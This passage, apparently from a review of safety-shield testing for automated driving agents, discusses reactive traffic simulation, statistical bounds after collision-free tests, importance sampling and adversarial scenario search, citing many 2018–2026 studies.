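The last two columns matter because a simulated car could avoid a crash by braking or turning harder than a real car can, which would hide the ego vehicle's mistakes. MTR's low collision count may partly reflect its high rate of implausible steering. VBD's vehicles almost always moved plausibly, but they hit the ego vehicle more often than MTR's did.

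Reaction time has a similar effect. In this comparison, each model chose new paths twice a second, so a vehicle could take up to half a second to respond. More frequent updates generally reduced collisions, though not for every model. The learned vehicles in nuPlan-R update ten times a second, which may let them respond faster than a human driver.

In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) train an unshielded driver in partly reactive traffic but test it with log replay. They argue that reactive vehicles in the test would make it hard to separate the quality of the driver from the accuracy of the traffic model.

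The collisions caused by traffic models in *ReactSim-Bench* support this argument. But log replay doesn't isolate the driver's quality either, since the driver was hit from behind in 60 of the 66 collisions that Bergamini and colleagues counted in replay. Yadav and Meisen themselves note that replay can teach a driver to wait for a gap that the recording guarantees. A collision rate from replay alone is therefore a poor estimate of how often a driver would crash in traffic that reacts.

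### Drivers that check their actions

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, tested a driver with a check that works much like a shield. A language model writes driving rules, which the system uses to rank possible actions. A second learned model predicts the outcome of each of the highest-ranked actions, and the car takes the one with the best predicted outcome. The check has no safety proof and depends on the accuracy of these predictions. When the researchers replaced the learned predictions with the assumption that everything keeps its current velocity, the collision rate on a simulated motorway rose from 5.67% to 8.47%.

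In log replay on highD, the driver collided or left its lane in 6.12% of episodes, compared with 12.78% for Plan-R1, a learned driver that was the best of the eight comparison methods. Cui and colleagues also used nuPlan's method to make the recorded vehicles react to the driver. They report that their driver kept its advantage, which suggests that the advantage did not depend on replay. They describe the collision rates as too high for real use and claim only an improvement over other methods.

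The same two drivers had collision rates of 5.67% and 12.83% on the simulated motorway, where the traffic was scripted and reactive. These rates are close to the highD figures, but the roads and starting positions also differed, so the similarity doesn't show that the type of traffic had no effect.

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, put a learned driver and a filter in every vehicle. The filter is a shield that replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one it can find. The vehicles cooperated and shared their positions, speeds and routes, with no delay or lost messages.

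The researchers compared filters based on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a safety margin may shrink. Some check only the next step. The researchers' own filter permits an action only if it predicts that braking every vehicle to a standstill would still be safe afterwards.

They chose partly trained drivers that crashed often, and put 16 vehicles in a roundabout or 12 at a junction for one minute at a time. Without filters, there were 1.39 collisions per kilometre. With five filters that check one step ahead, between 0.25 and 1.22 remained. Every one of those collisions followed a moment when the filter could find no action that met its conditions. With six filters that use a braking manoeuvre, including the researchers' own, there were none. (A crash between two vehicles counts twice, and touching the edge of the lane also counts.)

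Two of the six filters with no collisions still lost their safety guarantee, one in 14 of 60 runs and the other in 4. The collision rate does not count these failures, in which the vehicles reached positions from which the planned braking would no longer have kept the required safety margin.

This experiment changes the driver and the traffic together. When the researchers turn on the filter, it stops the ego vehicle from hitting others and others from hitting it. The zero-collision result therefore doesn't show how one filtered car would do among unfiltered ones. The researchers list mixed traffic with human drivers as future work.

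They also report no collisions in recorded roundabout traffic, covering 1,264 vehicles and 115 kilometres. But they replaced every human driver in the recordings with a filtered one, keeping only the vehicles' routes, starting times and starting states. They also excluded periods with any road users other than cars and vans, such as pedestrians or cyclists.

The filtered vehicles depended on this cooperation. The filter has no right-of-way rule, so a vehicle may enter the roundabout whenever doing so passes the filter's safety check. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating vehicle that was 3.89 seconds away (34 metres at 8.8 m/s). Filtered vehicles had the same chance at 1.39 seconds (12 metres). In one example, a circulating vehicle had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let another in. A replayed vehicle would not have braked, and a human driver might have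 braked too late.

Further training with the filter also made the drivers safer without it. With every filter switched off, they had 0.89 collisions per kilometre before this training and 0.04 afterwards. In the lane-changing study by Krasowski and colleagues, by contrast, agents trained with a shield crashed in about a quarter of tests once the shield was switched off. Xu and colleagues penalised their drivers for every correction the filter made, which probably explains much of the difference.

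### When reactive traffic makes a test easier or harder

Reactive traffic makes a test easier when the ego vehicle drives more cautiously than the human in the recording and the cars behind only have to slow down. This should help shielded agents more than most, because their shields often make them brake. A shielded agent that is often hit from behind in log replay could almost never be hit that way in learned traffic, even if it drives the same way.

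The test becomes harder if the driver relied on what other vehicles did in the recording, such as leaving a gap or moving off first at a junction. It can also become harder at junctions if the other vehicles respond only to the car ahead of them. A shielded agent would probably wait in these situations, so its collision rate could stay at zero in both kinds of traffic while the share of drives that reach the goal falls.

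Learned traffic could also break the assumptions behind a shield. In highway-env, scripted vehicles cannot brake harder than a fixed limit, so a shield that allows for that much braking accounts for their hardest stops. But several models in *ReactSim-Bench* often produced implausible acceleration, which could take a vehicle outside the area that the shield predicted. A collision that followed would not disprove the shield's guarantee. Researchers who test a shield in learned traffic should therefore record how often vehicles leave their predicted areas, to help tell a fault in the shield from a fault in the simulator.

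## How much a finite test with no collisions shows

Even a test with perfectly realistic traffic has a limited number of runs. A collision that happens once in 10,000 runs will probably not appear in a test of 100. Observing zero collisions therefore only sets an upper limit on the true collision rate, and that limit is high when there are few runs.

### The upper bound after zero collisions

Suppose every run has the same probability p of ending in a collision, and the runs are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the others. Then the probability that all N runs end without a collision is (1 − p)^N.

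A high value of p makes that result unlikely. By the usual convention, researchers rule out any value of p that would produce N clean runs less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

A good approximation is 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Runs without a collision | 95% upper bound | Approximation 3/N |
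|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A test with no collisions gives an upper bound on the collision rate, not an estimate of it. A driver that completes 20 runs without a collision might crash only once in a million runs. But a driver that crashes in one run out of ten would also complete 20 runs without a collision 12% of the time, so 20 runs are too few to reliably distinguish the two.

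The difference between one collision and none is also smaller than it looks. One collision in 2,000 runs raises the upper bound on the collision rate from 0.15% to 0.24%.

If the shield in Bouton and colleagues' junction test had only just met its target of a 0.01% collision rate, there would still have been a 37% chance of no collisions in 10,000 runs. Confirming that it met the target by testing alone would take about 30,000 runs without a collision.

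### Twenty runs with no other traffic

Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, tested a shield that stops a car from hitting the edges of the road. They simulated a model car 16 centimetres long, with no other vehicles, on four maps, including a German motorway interchange and an invented junction with winding lanes. The car made five 30-second runs on each map.

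The shield is another filter based on control barrier functions. It covers the car's outline with three circles and, every 0.05 seconds, limits how quickly each circle may approach either edge.

The researchers deliberately used a poorly trained driver. It had no collisions with the shield, and 364 in ten minutes of driving without it. The averages without the shield were 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions per run on the four maps. A single run could include several collisions because the simulator put the car back on the road after each one.

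Zero collisions in 600 seconds is strong evidence that the shield works. If collisions occur independently, this result limits the rate to about one every 200 seconds, compared with one every 1.6 seconds without the shield, so the shield cut the rate by a factor of at least about 120.

Twenty runs without a collision are much weaker evidence that the shielded car is safe. They are compatible with collisions in up to 14% of 30-second runs, averaged across the four maps. Each map had only five runs, so the upper bound for any single map is 45%.

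The case for the shield rests on a mathematical guarantee as well as the 20 runs, but the guarantee holds only if the shield can find an action that meets its constraints. Xu and colleagues warn that there may be no such action where the road narrows abruptly, especially if the car has little power to brake, accelerate or steer. Their simulated car could brake and accelerate at 40 m/s², more than three times the 11.5 m/s² assumed in the highway studies. A model car need not have the limits of a full-sized one, but such high limits make this failure less likely to appear in the test.

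### Short runs and long drives

A bound per run is hard to interpret without the length of the run. Suppose that the 0.15% bound from 2,000 clean runs applied to runs of 12 seconds. A 30-minute drive is as long as 150 of those runs, so its bound is:

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^150 ≈ 20%

If the chance of a collision is the same in every second of driving, the strength of the evidence depends only on the total driving time. Two thousand collision-free runs of 12 seconds add up to 6 hours and 40 minutes, which cannot rule out an average of one collision every 2 hours and 13 minutes. Lowering the upper bound on the chance of a collision in a half-hour drive to 1% would take about 45,000 collision-free runs, or 150 hours.

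Short runs miss some dangers, such as a shield that leads the car into a position with no safe way out just before the time limit. In the earlier example of a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stationary obstacle 35 metres ahead, the crash is already certain, but if the run ends half a second later, the study records no collision.

The shorter the run, the more often it can end before a developing collision occurs. The tests of *SanDRA*, the language-model driver, lasted six seconds. If a collision takes four seconds to develop, a run of that length can include only collisions that begin in its first two seconds, or the first third of the run. A 40-second run can include those that begin in the first 36 seconds, or 90% of the run.

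Some collisions also require several events in a row. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) shows a crash that began when a vehicle cut in and forced the car under test to brake. The braking gave a second vehicle the opportunity to change lanes 2.8 seconds later, which led to the crash. Short runs leave little time for a queue to form behind a cautious car, or for an impatient driver in that queue to attempt a risky overtake.

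Shields that require every plan to end in a safe state are less exposed to this problem, as long as their assumptions hold. For other shields, researchers could check at the end of each run whether the car still has a safe plan, and report the share of runs in which it doesn't. This could reveal cases like that of the filter for cooperating vehicles, which had no collisions but lost its safety guarantee in some runs.

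### Comparing the distance with human driving

A test of 100 runs, each lasting 40 seconds at 25 m/s, covers 100 kilometres. Feng and colleagues estimate that average US drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, or once every 850,000 kilometres. An average driver would therefore cover that distance without a crash about 99.99% of the time.

The upper bound on the collision rate from this test is one collision every 33 kilometres, about 25,000 times the human rate. An agent would have to drive about 2.5 million kilometres without a collision, or 2.5 million one-kilometre runs, to show with 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than an average driver.

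The comparison is rough, because the human rate presumably covers many kinds of road and a simulator may count light contact that no driver would report. But even if the human rate were wrong by a factor of ten, 100 kilometres would be far too short.

Deaths are rarer still. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that a car as safe as a human driver would travel 100 million miles on average before a fatal crash. By the same calculation as above, the car would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was at least that safe. Some commentators want automated cars to be up to 100 times safer than human drivers, which would raise the distance to as much as 30 billion miles.

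Dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them, a problem Liu and Feng call the "curse of rarity". A shield that works well makes this problem worse for testers, because it makes collisions rarer and therefore harder to measure.

### Runs that are too similar

The upper bound assumes that the runs are independent and representative of the traffic the claim is about. Many tests meet neither condition.

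Dependence between trials is easiest to spot when a study repeats runs. *DualShield*, the U-turn study, ran ten configurations ten times each. If all 100 trials were independent, the upper bound on the collision rate is 3%. If every repeat of a configuration was certain to end the same way, the study effectively had ten runs and the bound is 26%. The right figure is somewhere in between, depending on how much the repeats differed. For the 90 runs of *SanDRA* with set-based prediction and no traffic rules, which covered 30 starting situations, the range is 3.3% to 9.5%.

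Scenarios from recorded traffic also partly repeat each other, though less visibly. Those from the same highD recording share a road, a speed limit and often some vehicles. Running more highD scenarios lowers the bound for the dataset's six sites in fair weather, but provides no evidence about rain or other roads.

Random starting positions rarely produce the most dangerous combinations of conditions. Suppose a situation is dangerous only if another car is following too closely, the vehicle ahead is braking hard and the next lane is blocked. If each condition has a 1 in 20 chance and they are independent, all three occur together in an average of one in 8,000 starts. A test with 2,000 random starts then has only a 22% chance of including the combination at all.

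Some studies, including Wang and Althoff's, also remove starts for which the shield finds no safe plan. The upper bound then applies only to the remaining traffic, which is probably easier.

### Scenarios built to be rare

Testers can include more dangerous situations by searching recordings for them. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) tried this with nuPlan, the benchmark built from recorded city driving. They ran the rule-based planner PDM-Closed on a standard test set and found 51 scenarios in which it scored below 60%.

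Few of these cases were useful. Twenty resulted from faults in the simulation, such as the car starting off the road or an object suddenly appearing in front of it. In another eight, the simulated traffic behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. Thirteen involved basic mistakes, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The other ten were collisions with pedestrians or merging vehicles, which the researchers link to the way the simulator moves other road users. None was a lane change that required interaction with other drivers.

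The researchers therefore built their own test set, interPlan, by adding obstacles, people, vehicles or new goals to nuPlan scenarios. It has 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight types, including construction zones, accident sites, pedestrians stepping out near a bus stop, and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. Some vehicles in the lane-change scenarios are assertive and react to the ego vehicle only once it has fully entered their lane.

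PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 on ordinary nuPlan scenarios and 42 on interPlan. The table compares it with three other planners in the 30 lane-change scenarios:

| Planner | Collision-free | Reached the goal lane |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 100% | 0% |
| Intelligent driver model | 100% | 0% |
| Intelligent driver model with MOBIL lane changes | 80% | 52% |
| PDM-Closed with a language model choosing manoeuvres (Llama-7B) | 87% | 43% |

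The first two planners had no collisions in a lane-change test because they cannot change lanes. Both planners that could change lanes had collisions.

The pedestrian scenarios exposed a different weakness. PDM-Closed looks only two seconds ahead when it compares possible speeds. In two of the ten scenarios, a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian entered that two-second window. A shield that does not require a safe end state could fail in the same way, and a motorway test without pedestrians would not reveal this failure.

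Newer planners still score much lower on rare scenarios than on ordinary ones. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested several on nuPlan, interPlan and InterPlan-LongTail. They trained their own AWM-Planner against simulated traffic meant to cause failures.

| Planner | Ordinary nuPlan scenarios, reactive traffic | InterPlan10 | InterPlan-LongTail |
|---|---|---|---|
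| PDM-Closed | 91.64 | 41.81 | 45.93 |
| Plan-R1 | 90.04 | 40.95 | 34.89 |
| AWM-Planner | 90.71 | 45.92 | 40.70 |

These scores combine safety with progress and comfort, so the drop does not directly measure a change in collisions. Scores also depend on the choice of scenarios. PDM-Closed, for example, scored 69.64 on what Nie and colleagues call the full interPlan set. The results show that a high score on ordinary scenarios is poor evidence about unusual ones, but they do not cover shielded agents, since none of these planners had a separate shield.

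A test set like interPlan is useful for finding failures that an ordinary test would probably miss, but it cannot provide a collision rate for real roads. Hallgarten and colleagues designed the scenarios by hand or with simple rules, and nobody knows how often each one occurs in traffic. With only ten scenarios per type, even a result of no collisions would leave an upper bound of 26% on the collision rate for that type.

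### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in a test, then corrects the result for how rare they really are. Researchers need two sets of probabilities. P(x) is the probability of a run x in normal traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the modified test. Each run gets a weight:

W(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x)

The estimated collision rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a collision, divided by the total number of runs.

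In an invented example, another vehicle cuts in dangerously in one run out of 10,000. The agent crashes in 20% of those runs and never otherwise, so its true collision rate is 0.002%. An ordinary test of 1,000 runs has a 98% chance of finding no collisions.

Now the researchers change the simulator so that the cut-in happens in half of the runs:

1. In 1,000 runs, about 500 have a cut-in, and about 100 of those end in a collision.
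2. Each of these collisions has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002.
3. The estimated collision rate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002, or 0.002%.

This matches the true rate, and the estimate comes from about 100 collisions instead of probably none.

A modified test with no collisions is strong evidence only about the dangers that the researchers chose to make more common. If this test had produced none, the 500 runs with a cut-in would have shown that cut-ins cause very few collisions in normal traffic. But the 500 runs without a cut-in would have given a looser upper bound on the collision rate, 0.6% compared with 0.3% for 1,000 ordinary runs. For other dangers, researchers need another reason to believe that collisions cannot happen, such as a proof.

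### Accelerated tests in practice

The weights become hard to manage in longer runs because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per time step. Suppose a vehicle has a 1% chance of a dangerous manoeuvre at each step, and the test raises this to 20%. Every step without the manoeuvre multiplies the weight by 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24. After 100 such steps, the weight is nearly two billion, so one collision in such a run would outweigh all the other results. Liu and Feng say this is why most earlier methods of this kind could handle only short scenarios with a few vehicles.

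Feng and colleagues deal with this by altering only the most critical nearby vehicle, and only at dangerous moments, when a neural network sets the probability that it will make a hostile manoeuvre. Otherwise the ratio is exactly 1, so the weight doesn't change. When they trained the network, they discarded every step in which the other vehicles' actions made no real difference to the risk of a crash, which was 99.78% of the steps in their basic experiment.

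The tests used SUMO but replaced its collision-free standard drivers with drivers that choose manoeuvres according to probabilities taken from large driving datasets.

In the basic experiment, a simulated automated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. In normal traffic it crashed in about one run out of 6.3 million, so a study with 2,000 runs would almost certainly have reported zero collisions. In the modified traffic it crashed in about one run out of 310. After weighting, the crash rates from the modified traffic matched those from normal traffic within the test's precision, both overall and for each crash type.

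The researchers also calculated how many runs they needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. These are the results for a three-lane motorway, with total distances calculated from their figures:

| Length of each run | Runs in normal traffic | Total distance | Runs in modified traffic | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 million | 40 million km | 44,000 | 17,600 km |
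| 2 km | 25 million | 50 million km | 17,000 | 34,000 km |
| 4 km | 9.4 million | 38 million km | 4,500 | 18,000 km |
| 25 km | 1.7 million | 43 million km | 1,800 | 45,000 km |

In normal traffic, the required distance was roughly the same for short and long runs. Modified traffic reduced it by a factor of about 900 to 2,300. But even the smallest of these modified-traffic tests covered 17,600 kilometres, 176 times the total distance of 100 one-kilometre runs.

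To choose which manoeuvres to make more common, researchers have to guess how the car under test will respond, usually by using a stand-in model of it. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) addresses the gap between such models and the real car by combining several stand-ins and adjusting how much each one counts. The gap could be large for a shielded agent, because a cut-in that endangers an ordinary driver may be harmless to the agent, while situations in which its shield fails may appear safe in tests with the stand-in.

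Including some normal driving in the test limits the error when the stand-in model misjudges which manoeuvres are dangerous. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), the critical vehicle's behaviour is a mixture of normal driving and manoeuvres that the stand-in model rates as dangerous. If normal driving makes up 10% of the mixture, no single decision can multiply the weight by more than ten.

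### What reweighting cannot correct

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if every run that could end in a collision in normal traffic also has some chance of appearing in the modified test. Feng and colleagues found that one way of training their network did not meet this condition. If the network failed to identify a dangerous manoeuvre early on, it stopped selecting that manoeuvre, so the resulting crashes never occurred and the estimated crash rate was too low. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that kept selecting hostile manoeuvres.

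Situations missing from the model of normal traffic are a harder problem. Their P(x) is zero, so their weight is zero, and a collision in one of them adds nothing to the estimate even if a researcher puts the situation into the test by hand.

Feng and colleagues' simulation has a gap of this kind that matters for shields. Its vehicles cannot brake harder than 4 m/s², while the shields in the highway studies allow for braking of up to 11.5 m/s². The simulated traffic could therefore never break the shields' braking assumption, regardless of how many runs there were or how they were weighted. The simulation also covers only vehicles and the shape of the road, leaving out conditions such as weather.

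Wrong probabilities cause a similar error. In the invented example, if dangerous cut-ins really happened in one run out of 1,000 instead of one out of 10,000, the estimated collision rate would be ten times too low. More runs would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this bias. Liu and Feng warn that rare behaviour is especially hard to model, because a tiny absolute error in a probability of one in a million can matter greatly. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) adds that rare-event methods commonly rely on simplified traffic models, which can make the simulation less realistic.

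Crash records may supply some situations that ordinary driving data lack. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which finds records of real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles. Researchers would still have to estimate how often each situation occurs on the road to turn the results into a collision rate.

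## Adversarial traffic, sensing errors and delay

In adversarial testing, a search program controls one or more of the other road users and looks for any movement that makes the ego vehicle crash. Within a few dozen runs, it can find a combination of events that random starts might produce once in several thousand runs. Like importance sampling, this method fills a test with dangerous manoeuvres, but it does not correct the result for their rarity.

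### How a search finds a collision

In its simplest form, the search solves this problem:

minimise J(x) = min over t of d(t, x), for x in X

Here x is everything the adversary does during the run, such as its speed and when it changes lane, and X is the set of movements the researchers allow. The gap between the two vehicles at time t is d(t, x), so J(x) is the smallest gap in the run, and a value of zero means a collision.

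In an invented example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s. It starts to brake 0.4 seconds after another car cuts in, at 6 m/s². One iteration of the search goes like this:

1. The search picks a cut-in at 25 m/s, 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle.
2. The simulator runs it. The gap shrinks by 4.1 metres before the speeds match, so J is 7.9 metres.
3. The search changes the adversary's speed to 22 m/s and runs the simulator again. J falls to 3.5 metres.
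4. Because the score improved, the next attempt goes further in the same direction.

At 20 m/s, the ego vehicle hits the other car at a relative speed of 2 m/s, and the search has found a collision.

The score is useful even when no run ends in a crash. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) uses a similar score to measure how close each run came to breaking a safety requirement, and recommends examining runs that barely passed more closely. For a shielded agent with no collisions, the lowest scores would show whether it usually missed by metres or by centimetres.

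The collision rate from an adversarial search does not estimate risk on ordinary roads. If 60 of 100 runs end in a crash, the 60% depends on how good the search is and how long it ran, because each run builds on the ones before it. Nobody knows how often the movements in those 60 runs occur in ordinary traffic. A search that finds no collision is usually better evidence of safety than the same number of random runs without one, but it gives no upper bound on the collision rate, since its runs are neither independent nor representative.

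### Collisions in which the car did nothing wrong

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely collision instead of just any collision. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used it on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car followed the intelligent driver model and had no shield. The search controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. It learned by trial and error from this reward:

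- 0 if the run ends in a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if time runs out first
- −M at every other step, where M measures how unusual the adversary's action was

A pedestrian who ends up 2 metres from the car scores better than one who ends up 5 metres away, and sudden lunges incur a larger penalty than ordinary walking.

This search mostly found collisions the car could not have prevented. In a second experiment, with two cars and two pedestrians, the lead car typically stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it. This counted as a failure because the pedestrian and the car came within half a metre of each other.

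To screen out such cases, the researchers added Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone obeyed them. RSS defines a safe distance lengthwise and another sideways. A situation is dangerous when two road users are closer than both distances, and each must then make a "proper response", such as braking at or above a minimum rate. The modified search rewards a collision only if the car's response was improper for more than a set share of the run.

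The researchers drew 1,000 sequences of actions from each version of the search and kept those that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, every collision included some improper behaviour, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these collisions, measurement errors made the car drive straight at a pedestrian who had stepped out in front of it.

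Corso and colleagues also show a collision in which the car behaved properly at every step. The pedestrian approached from the side, and the situation became dangerous along the car's direction of travel only when the pedestrian was already close. The car braked hard, as the rules require, but the pedestrian still hit its front corner.

A study that counted only at-fault collisions under RSS would record that run as collision-free. That may be fair, but it reflects only how the car responded once the danger existed. These rules did not require the car to slow down earlier, as a careful human driver might have done on seeing someone walking towards the road.

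The verdict also depends on the settings. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car had no built-in delay, and they warn that the settings affect which failures the search finds.

In *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020) search directly for runs in which the ego vehicle breaks the RSS rules for motorways. They wrote the rules as formulas that give each run a score, which is positive if the vehicle kept the rules and negative if it broke them. For example, if a rule required braking of at least 4 m/s², braking at 5 m/s² would score +1 and braking at 3 m/s² would score −1. They then search for the run with the lowest score.

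The formulas restrict only the ego vehicle, while the two other vehicles manoeuvre at random. A crash that another vehicle causes counts only if the ego vehicle also broke a rule. A broken rule counts even if nobody crashes, which could be useful for shielded agents because it can expose bad driving that a collision count of zero would hide.

### Would a careful driver have crashed?

Another way to judge a collision is to put a different driver in the ego vehicle and see whether it crashes too. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, built an adversary called CARS and checked each collision it caused as follows:

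1. They kept the adversary's path exactly as it was.
2. They kept the ego vehicle on its original path but let a reference driver control its speed.
3. If the reference driver avoided the collision, they attributed the original collision to the driver under test.

Their main reference is the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), which comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping and brakes harder as risk grows. They repeated the check with a Japanese model of a careful and competent driver (CC-JP) and with RSS.

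Whether a collision counts as the agent's fault can depend on the reference driver's reaction time. In the earlier cut-in at 20 m/s, a reference driver who brakes at 8 m/s² after 0.4 seconds avoids the other car by 1.75 metres, so the collision is the agent's fault. If the reference driver brakes equally hard but only after 0.75 seconds, they hit the other car at about 5 m/s, and the same collision counts as unavoidable.

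Xiao and colleagues compared CARS with three other adversaries, STRIVE, SafeSim and Bezier-CAT, in recorded city traffic. They also used CARS on Chinese highways and German roundabouts without retraining. The table shows the share of collisions that each reference driver would have avoided. The last column shows the average share of time steps in which the adversary exceeded the researchers' limits for plausible acceleration, braking, jerk or cornering.

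| Adversary and traffic | FSM | CC-JP | RSS | Implausible steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE, city | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |
| SafeSim, city | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT, city | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| CARS, city | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |
| CARS, highway | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 0.00% |
| CARS, roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% | 2.32% |

The main reference driver would have avoided only about one in 14 of the collisions with STRIVE, so a high collision count against that adversary would be weak evidence about the driver under test. With CARS in city traffic, 73.8% of the collisions were ones that all three reference drivers would have avoided, and 2.2% were ones that none of them would have. Whether the driver under test is at fault in the remaining 24% depends on which reference is used.

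These percentages are shares of the collisions that CARS produced, so they do not measure how often the tested drivers crashed. The drivers were learned planners without a separate shield.

The method has two weaknesses. First, all three reference drivers only brake along the original path, so steering might have prevented a collision that none of them avoided. The researchers link the lower roundabout figures partly to this, because many conflicts there come from the side. Second, the adversary's path is fixed, as in log replay. If the reference driver slows down early, an adversary that reacts could still hit it. An attributed collision therefore shows only that a careful driver would have avoided the adversary on that particular path.

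Simpler checks of whether a collision was avoidable prove less. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) looks at the last two seconds before a collision and assumes braking of 6.5 m/s² to decide whether the car could have avoided it. The paper says neither number comes from an external standard and calls the resulting rate "weak evidence" of a correctable fault.

### Is it fair to test with an adversary?

Adversarial tests can be unfair because a sufficiently hostile driver can hit any car. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) gives the example of a very slow car that cuts in front of a fast one and makes a crash unavoidable. A shield should not fail a test because of a collision like this.

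Researchers can restrict the adversary to plausible movements. In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024), adversaries with wide limits on acceleration and steering caused collisions that hardly ever happen on real roads, such as two cars meeting rear to rear. Once human driving data guided the adversary, the researchers classed all of its collisions as natural. *Dynasto* (2026) trains an adversary in highway-env and rewards it only for failures that pass a validity check, which should exclude collisions caused by the adversary's own unrealistic driving.

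Another response is to limit the adversary to creating situations that the ego vehicle could still escape. *FREA* (2024) trains its adversary with this restriction. That adversary still produced many near misses, while two adversaries without the restriction caused many severe collisions.

Escapable situations are hard to identify. *SaFeR* (2026) defines the "largest feasible region" as the set of states from which the ego vehicle could theoretically avoid a collision. In practice, researchers estimate this region from the situations that one particular driver escapes, and a better driver might escape more. The estimate therefore covers only part of the region, and a test based on it leaves out some hard but fair situations.

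Designers of proof-based shields are in a better position because their software already computes a set of states from which the car can stay safe. The 2018 paper uses such sets to generate difficult tests for cruise control and lane keeping. A tester could do the same with a shield by starting each run just inside the edge of its safe set, where a small error in the model is most likely to cause a collision. This would test the proof fairly because the proof covers every starting state.

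Plausible driving can still break a shield's assumptions. CARS treats acceleration or braking above 7 m/s² as implausible, and the shields in the section on proofs allow for more than that, either 8 or 11.5 m/s². But those shields also assume that other vehicles leave a safe distance when they cut in. An adversary could break that assumption while staying within the braking limits, as impatient human drivers do.

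### Attacks on shielded drivers

Few published tests attack a shielded driving agent. The clearest results are still from Yan and colleagues, who forced cut-ins in CARLA and measured collision rates of 13.4% in multi-lane traffic and 7.1% on a two-lane road. The other vehicles were designed to be adversarial, but a search that adapted to the shield might have caused more collisions.

Other evidence is further from ordinary driving. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shielded agent learned to reach its goal while persistently avoiding an adversary. However, both moved on a small grid, and the shield accounted for the worst the adversary could do. *GuardAD* (2026) tests a safety check on language models that make driving decisions. The check lowered accident rates when attackers tried to mislead the model, but the rates remained higher than without an attack.

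When a shielded agent does crash, the researchers should find out which of the following happened:

| What happened | How to check | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary broke an assumption of the proof | Search the log for hard braking, close cut-ins or other behaviour outside the limits | The theorem does not cover this run |
| The shield failed although every assumption held | Find no such behaviour, and confirm that the run began in a safe state | The software or the proof contains an error |
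| No driver could have escaped | Try every possible combination of braking and steering from the moment the danger began | The collision is no evidence against the agent |

A collision can fit both the top and bottom rows, as in the 2018 example, where the slow car breaks the safe-distance assumption and also leaves no escape. The middle and bottom rows cannot both apply, because a valid proof implies that a safe plan existed for as long as its assumptions held.

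Many readers will care most about collisions that a careful driver would have avoided even though the adversary broke an assumption. The theorem remains correct in these cases, but the car drove worse than a person could have. Forced cut-ins probably produce some of these collisions, but Yan and colleagues' rate of 13.4% does not show how many. Testing reference drivers in the scenarios that led to collisions would help to estimate the number.

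A test can also look for errors in the proof. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) derives a condition on the starting positions and speeds of two cars at a junction, and proves that the ego vehicle can avoid a collision whenever the condition holds, whatever the other car does within its limits. In simulations that varied the other car's behaviour, no run that met the condition ended in a collision. Of the starting situations that failed the condition, 90% led to a collision in at least one simulation, so the condition ruled out few safe situations. These results support the proof but don't show what happens when the other driver exceeds those limits.

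### Noisy measurements and lost frames

Sensor errors can break a shield's assumptions even without adversarial traffic. Cameras and radar measure positions and speeds with some error, and sometimes miss a vehicle.

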